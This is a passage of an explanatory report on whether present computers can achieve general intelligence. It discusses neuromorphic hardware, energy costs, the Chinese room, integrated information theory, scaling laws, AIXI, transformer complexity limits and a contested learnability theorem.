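Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's organisation, keep each weight next to the unit that uses it. Their units communicate in brief pulses called spikes, as neurons do, and use very little energy until a spike arrives. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several of these chips. Intel's Loihi 2 has up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections. Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion neurons. IBM's NorthPole also keeps memory and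 processing together but doesn't rely on spikes. On image recognition, it is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformers on an edge GPU (a small graphics chip for use outside data centres) and used half the energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a similar project that used as little as a tenth of the energy that edge GPUs use.

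These are useful savings, but the models are tiny by current standards, and a small graphics chip is easier to beat than a data centre. Some of the saving may also come from the software, because Abreu and colleagues used a model that avoids the large multiplications transformers need, and compared it with transformers running on the other chip. None of these chips can compute anything that an ordinary computer can't.

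### When does a high cost become an impossibility?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 6,000 brains. Because the rack serves many people at once, comparing single tasks is fairer. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours on a typical text request, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Many requests would take a person longer than that, though a long job for an AI agent uses far more energy.

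Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning. Meta needed about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 22 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as 6,000 brains use in their first 20 years. But Meta could copy the model once it was trained, while every child has to learn from the start.

Neuromorphic chips haven't come close to the brain's efficiency either. Hala Point draws up to 2,600 watts, and a version with as many neurons as a brain would draw nearly 200 kilowatts at that rate, even though its neurons are much simpler than real ones.

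How much inefficiency can strong AI afford? Suppose that a machine could do whatever one person does, but needed many times the power of a brain, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Power compared with a brain | Total power | Electricity for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $2 |
| 1 million times | 20 megawatts | $2,000 |
| 1 billion times | 20 gigawatts | $2 million |
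| 1 trillion times | 20 terawatts | $2 billion |

A machine using a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost less to run than most people's wages. At a million times, it would be too expensive for ordinary office work but might be worth it for designing a drug. At a billion times, it would need as much electricity as a large country, and at a trillion times, about as much energy as all of humanity uses now. So the power needed makes a machine impossible only somewhere in the lower half of the table, and better chips can reduce that power.

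The problem is much worse when the work or memory required multiplies as a task gets bigger. If every extra word in a conversation multiplied the work by ten, a chip a thousand times as efficient would allow only three more words. A table of stored answers to every possible conversation has this problem, and so does an ordinary computer that stores every amplitude of a quantum computer. If thinking needed a large quantum computation, strong AI might be impossible in practice on present computers even though a Turing machine could do it in principle. For now, the estimates of decoherence make it unlikely that thinking needs such a computation. Separating processor and memory makes computers slower and increases their energy use, but it doesn't make the requirements multiply in this way.

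### The Chinese room

Searle's objection to computers is about understanding, so it would apply even to a fast, cheap and perfectly competent computer. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, although the story never mentioned this. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

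Searle replied with the Chinese room, imagining himself as the man who answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Unknown to him, the writing he receives consists of background information, a story and some questions about it. He can recognise the characters only by their shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to three steps:

1. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, there is some program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
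2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI in this sense is false.

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but argue that he is only one part of the system. According to this systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole: the man, the rule book, the papers and everything written on them. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

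This answer assumes that the man must understand whatever goes on inside him. Yet most people couldn't explain the complicated calculations their brains do when they catch a ball. The philosopher David Cole also points out that if someone passed in a question in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?", the reply wouldn't give Searle's height or opinions. Cole argues that if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone else, whose memories and beliefs come from the program. A single machine could run two such characters, one who spoke only Chinese and another who spoke only Korean.

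Searle rightly objects that the systems reply assumes, without proof, that there is understanding somewhere in the Chinese room. But he needs to prove that there is none, and the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese can't establish that.

Supporters of the robot reply think that the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, it could connect the word for hamburger with actual hamburgers. Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man could process them without knowing that they came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he sent out might be moving the robot's arms. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it looks for understanding only in the man. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of connection between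 symbols and things, and that Searle's example doesn't show that every sort of connection is wrong.

The brain-simulator reply replaces Schank's program with one that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Its proponents argue that if we deny that this program understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand anything. He thinks such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever it is about real brain tissue that produces a mind.

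It seems absurd that water pipes could understand Chinese, but it seems nearly as absurd that a kilogram and a half of wet cells could. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warn against relying on such reactions. Someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw no light might reject the theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. The theory is correct, but the magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible light.

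Searle accepts that machines can think, writing that "we are precisely such machines." He allows that an artificial one could understand, as he believes present computers can't, if it had the right causal powers, perhaps even with a different chemistry from ours. But that understanding need not improve its answers, because he stipulates from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

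### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) also treats hardware as decisive, though its subject is consciousness. Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and concludes that a physical system can have them only if its parts affect one another so tightly that describing the parts separately would lose something. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost, and according to IIT, a system whose Φ is zero has no consciousness.

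Φ depends on physical connections, so two devices that behave identically can have different Φ values. For example, a device can report whether someone has pressed a button an odd number of times by using a loop in which each new state depends on the last. For up to a hundred presses, a chain of a hundred stages can give the same reports, with each stage passing its result only forward. In IIT, a system without feedback has a Φ of zero. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions a similar pair from Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, and compares it to a brain and a digital simulation of that brain.

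A computer simulating a brain represents billions of neurons that all affect one another, but its transistors are still wired in the same modular way as when it runs a spreadsheet. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that such a computer would remain unconscious, however detailed the simulation. Under IIT, though, a neuromorphic machine made of silicon could be conscious if its physical connections were like those of a natural brain.

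The main criticism is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Researchers judge whether people are conscious of something by what they say and do. But a larger network without feedback could do anything that a network with feedback does over a limited time, just as the chain of stages matches the loop. Both networks would give the same reports in every experiment. IIT implies that the network with feedback might be conscious and the other is not, but no such experiment could confirm this. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

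Defenders of IIT reply that they can test the theory on people, who are certainly conscious, and then extend it to machines. For example, they can check whether Φ drops in the right parts of the brain during deep sleep. But success in people would support several theories, including ones in which only the computation matters, and wouldn't settle which of them to apply to a computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a possible version of IIT that still requires integration but looks for it in how the software is organised. Under that version, a program on ordinary hardware could qualify as conscious.

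Φ is also extremely hard to calculate because it requires comparing a huge number of ways to divide the system. The roundworm's 302 neurons can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Researchers therefore have to use rough substitutes for Φ when studying anything as large as a brain.

Like Searle, supporters of IIT don't claim that unconscious machines would be less capable. *What we are is more than what we do* even allows that artificial general intelligence "may soon replicate any human capacity". If IIT is correct, a computer could do every job that people do without experiencing any of it. Running the same program on the right kind of brain-like chip might produce consciousness, but it wouldn't improve the work.

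## Does making computers faster bring them closer to general intelligence?

Quantum and neuromorphic machines are a small part of AI. Companies put most of their money into more and faster ordinary chips, the kind premise 3 is about. If present computers are heading in the wrong direction, making them faster takes them further from the goal. Writers have made this point using analogies with trucks, trees, skyscrapers and dogs, but several of them expected computers to become intelligent.

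### Trucks, trees, skyscrapers and dogs

In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (2018), Marks disputes the view that AI will match the brain once computers have enough processing power. He tells an old joke about a man who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound and sells them for one. When the man loses money, his accountant tells him he needs a bigger truck. Marks argues that a bigger computer won't start having new ideas, because computers can only calculate, just as trucks can only haul things.

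*For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (Mind Matters, 2021) compares a sports car and a tractor heading for a cliff. The sports car gets there first, but that doesn't make its driver smarter. In the essay's numerical example, a supercomputer tries to solve x + 2 = 5 but checks only negative numbers, while a pocket calculator starts at 0 and counts up. The calculator finds the answer on its fourth attempt, and the supercomputer never finds it.

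In the 1960s, the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. His argument was about AI programs rather than computer speed. The programs had done well on simple problems and then stalled, and he thought gradual improvement would not get them to the goal. He wanted researchers to abandon this approach and perhaps make more basic discoveries first.

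Deutsch wrote in 2012 that hoping to create AGI without understanding how it works is like expecting a skyscraper to fly once it is tall enough. But in an abridged version of his essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted, he argues from his simulation principle that AGI must be possible, and adds that a single idea may be all that is missing.

Axbom (2024) quotes a version from Alan Blackwell's book *Moral Codes*, in which an aeroplane that flies fast enough eventually lays an egg. Blackwell aims it at people who expect more powerful learning algorithms to develop emotions and consciousness, so his version is partly about experience rather than ability.

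In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He wanted to distinguish a mind that is only faster than ours from one that is better, and he added that the dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first. He also expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because hardware was improving steadily.

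John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were already fast enough for AI "if only we knew how to program them".

So the analogy doesn't support premise 2. Deutsch, Vinge and McCarthy all thought the right program would work on a computer, which is the weaker version of the sceptical argument.

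### What the analogy assumes

The analogy assumes that a faster machine only repeats the same procedure more quickly. The man with the tomatoes loses a dollar on every pound, so he would lose more with a bigger truck. But if the farmers charged only fifty cents a pound for a large truckload, the accountant would be right.

Marks supports his version with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that extra speed doesn't make anything new computable. That is true, but it doesn't show that speed is unimportant for intelligence. If some program is intelligent, Turing's 1936 machine could in principle have run it, and slowness would have been the only obstacle.

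Mind Matters concludes from the equation that only the programmer's knowledge makes a computer smart, because the programmer decides where it looks. But a third program could try 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and so on. It takes six attempts instead of four, but it will eventually solve any equation that has a whole-number solution, even if the programmer doesn't know where the solution is. Making this program faster lets it solve more equations in the time available.

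Repeating a procedure can also produce something new. A person working through a long problem on paper thinks the same way on page ten as on page one, but can use the work on the first nine pages. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He noted that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper. A fast enough person could therefore carry out any program, while a dog couldn't follow the instructions. Similarly, language models often do better on hard problems when they can write out more reasoning before answering, although their weights stay the same.

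### Does the halting problem make speed useless?

Mind Matters also argues, this time without an analogy, that faster computers can't reach human intelligence because no amount of speed solves the halting problem. A machine as intelligent as a person would need abilities such as understanding language, driving without help, recognising images as well as humans and playing any game better than a human. Computers can manage narrow cases of these, it argues, but "general solutions always run up against the halting problem".

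But people don't have general solutions either. Recognising images as well as humans do can't require solving the halting problem, because humans manage without solving it. Some items on the list don't involve the halting problem at all. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, so a computer with enough time could work out the best move in each.

A related argument is that for many problems the work grows so steeply with size that faster hardware barely helps. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that the proofs behind this argument are usually about methods that must give an exact answer in every case, including the worst. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method is fast for every list, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711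 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. McCarthy similarly argues that AI needs only to be as good as people are at problems that no algorithm can solve in general.

### Searching for a chess move

The analogy works much better for plain search. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. A full-width search considers all of them, then all the replies to each, and so on, so every further move multiplies the work by 35:

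| Moves ahead, counting both players' | Positions to examine |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1.5 million |
| 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion |

A computer that is ten times as fast can search only about 0.65 of a move further ahead (log 10 / log 35). One that is a thousand times as fast can search about 1.9 moves further.

A better search procedure helps far more than a faster computer. Suppose a program has found a good move and is examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that makes the second move worse than the first, it can drop the second move without looking at the other replies. In the best case, this shortcut lets the program look nearly twice as far ahead. McCarthy wrote that beating a world champion requires examining 200 million positions a second. In three minutes at that speed, a program can search almost seven moves ahead without the shortcut and up to about 13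 with it. Reaching 13 without the shortcut would require a computer billions of times as fast.

Speed did help in chess, however, contrary to the analogy of the man in the tree. Dreyfus reported that a famous program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, which he blamed on the explosive growth in the number of positions. Deep Blue later beat the world champion with a combination of shortcuts, chess knowledge and enormous speed. McCarthy was unimpressed, because he thought chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He expected that once people understood how good players think, they would write programs that needed far less computation.

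AlphaZero needed far less computation during a game than Stockfish, the conventional chess program it beat. In DeepMind's tests, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million or so. It could search less because it had spent nine hours learning which positions were promising, while 5,000 specialised chips generated games for it to learn from. Nobody had worked out how good players think. Fast hardware was still essential, but DeepMind did most of the computing before the match began.

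### Learning turns speed into a different procedure

Before training, the toy digit reader described earlier answers "0" to every picture, and running it a million times as fast would only produce that answer sooner. Using the extra speed for training instead would change the weights, and therefore the program that reads the next picture.

Training can also be too slow to be worth trying. Researchers have known how to train networks with backpropagation since the 1980s. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, took about six days to train on two graphics chips. On chips a thousand times slower, it would have taken 16 years. In *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, the computer scientist Humphrys says he thinks faster machines have suddenly made older algorithms useful throughout the history of AI.

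Speed also helps researchers find out which direction is right. Vinge expected the software for machine intelligence to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and so to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A computer that is a thousand times as fast can finish a three-year experiment in about a day, so researchers can abandon a bad idea much sooner.

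In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, and estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do its work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied by that and got 100 trillion instructions a second. A single modern AI chip can do more arithmetic than this, but it isn't intelligent without the right program.

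Moravec knew that his figure depended on how closely a program copied the brain's workings. In an essay on the website Edge, he conceded that a more abstract program might run on an ordinary computer of the time, as McCarthy believed. But he thought that finding such a program could take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses", or be beyond human ability. So a faster computer might make up for some missing ingenuity by running a program that is less efficient but easier to find.

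### How much does more training buy?

For language models, researchers can estimate the benefit of more training with formulas called scaling laws. They measure a model's error by its loss, which is low if the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. DeepMind researchers proposed this formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text.

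In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found mistakes in the original estimates and recalculated them, getting E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the last two terms come to 0.157, so the loss is 1.974. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.2 equally likely pieces of text.

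Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute. The last two terms then fall to a total of 0.069 and the loss to 1.886, equivalent to choosing among 6.6 pieces. Even a perfect predictor would face the equivalent of 6.2. So a hundred times the compute removes a little over half of the avoidable loss, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what is left.

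These returns diminish steadily, as they do in chess. But a faster chess computer follows the same rules further ahead, while the larger model has different weights and may be able to do things the smaller one couldn't. The formula doesn't predict what those things will be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calls this the main uncertainty about scaling.

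Scaling laws have also changed how developers use their compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that each tenfold increase in compute cut the total loss by about 11%, and advised using most of the extra compute to train larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers suggested increasing weights and training text in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better because it had learned from over four times as much text.

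### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It opens with the claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Cook, *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*). Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but programs that used search or learning on faster computers later overtook them. Rogers (2026) recalls a joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

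Sutton doesn't think speed is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, he says AI also needs "fancy algorithms" that keep improving as they get more computation. Researchers have to choose which algorithms to pursue. Chess is an example of how much this choice matters, because a computer that is a thousand times faster lets a full-width search look fewer than two moves further ahead.

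In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity. Image-labeling networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also pointed out that these methods need far more examples than people do, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. These are good reasons to expect limits to scaling, though Sutton could answer that the designers' contribution is small compared with what the network learns.

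Sutton himself isn't sure that large language models prove the bitter lesson, though many people read their rise that way. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, he agreed that these models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also contain a great deal of human knowledge and that the supply of human writing will run out. He argued that they learn what a person would say, not what would happen if they acted. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rogers also sees the reliance on human knowledge as a "loophole" in the bitter lesson.

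This is the wrong-direction argument applied to learning systems. Training improves a system's performance on whatever is measured, so if the measure is wrong, more compute makes the system better at the wrong thing.

Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Developers already train such models by trial and error on mathematical problems, where a program can check the answer, and the models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world from experience. He conceded that developers could in principle start with human knowledge, but he thinks that in practice they become too attached to it. This prediction about researchers doesn't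 show that a language model is the wrong place to start.

### What unlimited speed could do

In theory, enough speed could make up for having no direction. A computer can try every program, as the third program for solving x + 2 = 5 tried every whole number.

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI that does something like this. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how its surroundings work. A hypothesis n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler ones count for more. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. This result includes computable environments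 that are non-ergodic, a kind that Landgrebe and Smith think no program can handle.

No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine which of the programs will ever produce their next output. Hutter therefore described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and gives each one time t. Each program recommends an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward, and at each step it takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl is itself a short program that people already know how to write. With unlimited speed, it would do at least as well as any of the programs it keeps.

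Each action takes about t × 2ˡ operations. There are around 10³⁰ possible programs of up to 100 bits, about the size of 12 letters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to test them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could only handle programs ten bits longer, or little more than one extra letter. A useful program is at least thousands of bits long, so speed can make up for an unguided search only in principle.

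Practical versions of AIXI have to search more cleverly. A much-reduced version from 2011 learned to play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge model to predict varied text may roughly approximate the prediction part of AIXI, since both favour short descriptions of the data. They think this gives some theoretical support to current methods, but admit the argument is incomplete and inconclusive.

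### Speed and direction in recent progress

Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly "effective compute" is growing, which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently algorithms use it. Their yearly factors multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over ten years, they would come to:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.5 | 58 |
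| More money spent on hardware | 2.5 | 9,500 |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 | 59,000 |

Of these three sources of growth, better hardware is the smallest and the only one that resembles making a computer faster. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a sixth of the growth, while spending accounts for nearly two-fifths and better algorithms for a little under half. All three figures are uncertain, and one estimate for recent models puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year instead of threefold.

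Extra hardware can run more copies of a model, which gets more work done but doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The extra copies may still matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed AI task fell by a factor of four every year, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Large numbers of copies might also achieve things together that one copy could not.

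Better algorithms, whether they come from breakthroughs or many small changes, are improvements in direction, because the computer follows a different procedure. But the factor of 3 measures how much less compute is needed to match a score that older methods had already reached, such as AlexNet's on image recognition. It can't show whether the new algorithms could do something the old ones couldn't do even with unlimited compute.

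## Are there proofs that present AI designs cannot get there?

A proof could show that a design will never be able to do something, however much compute it gets, which benchmarks can't show. Researchers have offered proofs about transformers, learning from data and producing text one piece at a time. None of these proofs depends on premise 2. Researchers use them to question whether present AI designs can arrive at an intelligent algorithm, while allowing that one could exist, so the proofs belong to the weaker version of the sceptical argument.

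### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer turns each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, and further arithmetic then changes each list separately. All the tokens go through a layer at the same time, which suits parallel chips but also fixes how many steps can happen one after another. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work before it produces the next token, however long the question is.

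Computer scientists study this kind of computation using circuits made of gates. Each gate takes in 0s and 1s and puts out a single 0 or 1. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input's length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Multiplying and sorting are both in TC⁰.

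*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Those proofs allow the numbers inside the network to gain a few digits as the input gets longer. If the precision is fixed, the transformer can do even less. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that it then has no equivalent of the MAJORITY gate, so it can't always tell whether a very long string has more 1s than 0s.

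A shuffling puzzle probably lies outside TC⁰. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and the solver must work out where the ball ends up after a list of swaps, each between two cups. Following the list in order takes one round per swap, and most researchers believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length. They believe the same about determining whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the TC⁰ result as evidence that a transformer can't answer such questions directly.

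Nobody has proved these beliefs. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ is smaller than P as an open question. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

The limit also applies only as the lists grow without end. A network can combine the swaps in pairs instead of taking them in order, so that a thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds a single one. A million swaps need only 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers could therefore, in principle, handle longer lists than anyone will give it, though it may never learn this method in training.

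### Writing out the steps

Developers now train most leading models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for another pass through its layers. In the cups puzzle, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It can then work out the next position from only the last position and the next swap, which is easy in one pass.

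Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, and Kolaitis and Sengupta bring together their results and later ones:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cups puzzle, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape can do |
| About n² | The one-way streets problem too |
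| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can compute |

In the proof for the lower rows, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol the machine writes, the head's move and the machine's next state. The transformer has no tape, so it uses these records to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there and reads off what the machine wrote.

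The machine that adds 2 and 1, from the start of this report, shows why this is necessary. Its tape begins as 111011. In its first five steps it moves right four times and left once, which puts it back on the fourth square. The input has a 0 there, but the machine replaced it with a 1 in step 4, so the transformer has to look up that 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues that the kind of attention in real models is also enough to imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps. Real models don't have unlimited steps, and they can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, such as the 256,000 tokens Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial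 number of steps would probably cost too much in practice.

A model can also get more steps without writing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which repeatedly send their internal numbers through the same layers before producing any text. Leaving aside randomness, these can compute whatever a chain of thought can in the same number of rounds.

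So it is fair to say that a transformer can't reason in many steps in a single pass, because information flows only one way through it. But this doesn't rule out such reasoning by chatbots, which can use many passes. In 2023 the limit also fairly described much of what chatbots did, and Merrill and Sabharwal could cite tests in which GPT-4 did worse the more steps depended on one another. However, the proofs about chains of thought show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

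### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that training can't find them. They are cognitive scientists and computer scientists who accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

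The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b, which Dr. Ingenia draws from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A behaves as a person might, and |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. If two out of ten behaviours would be human-like, A has to succeed a little more than 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't need to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

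This is a very low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that no practical method can clear it. Their proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which. The proof goes like this:

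1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so there is no such method.

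Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that seem human only because nobody has tested them hard enough. They extend this to abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the theorem by building a mind in parts, because combining the parts would be intractable too.

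### Which distribution did they prove it for?

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the weak point in the proof. AI-by-Learning is explained with D as a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof uses whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those artificial examples, in which case step 2 fails. The proof works only for a method that can learn from every distribution, and Dr. Ingenia needs far less than that.

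Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the theorem by applying its reasoning to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, and "prove" that no program can learn to label the photographs. AlexNet learned to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

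Van Rooij and colleagues require D to be a distribution that a fast program can draw samples from, and van Rooij has stressed this restriction in defending the result. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people. For instance, the "behaviour" could be the output of a cryptographic function applied to the situation, and such functions are meant to be impossible to learn from examples.

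Human behaviour might contain something just as hard to learn, since people can carry out algorithms and some of what they do may look like the output of a scrambling function. Guerzhoy considers this way of repairing the argument and doubts that it works. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and data that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. People also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down.

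The theorem is therefore a worst-case result. Computer scientists had long known that some distributions defeat any fast learner, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is one of them, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He points out that learning methods have built-in biases towards some patterns, and that the right biases can make a structured problem easy even if a blind search would be hopeless.

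Two kinds of evidence suggest that human behaviour is learnable, at least in large part. First, children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, helped by an evolved brain, which is the sort of built-in leaning Guerzhoy means. Second, language models predict the next word somebody writes, which is a piece of human behaviour, far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the difficulty appears only in more complex situations. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't specify how complex those situations have to be.

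Some later work in cognitive science still cites the theorem as having shown that human-level AI by machine learning is infeasible.

### Does the theorem survive the results of 2026?

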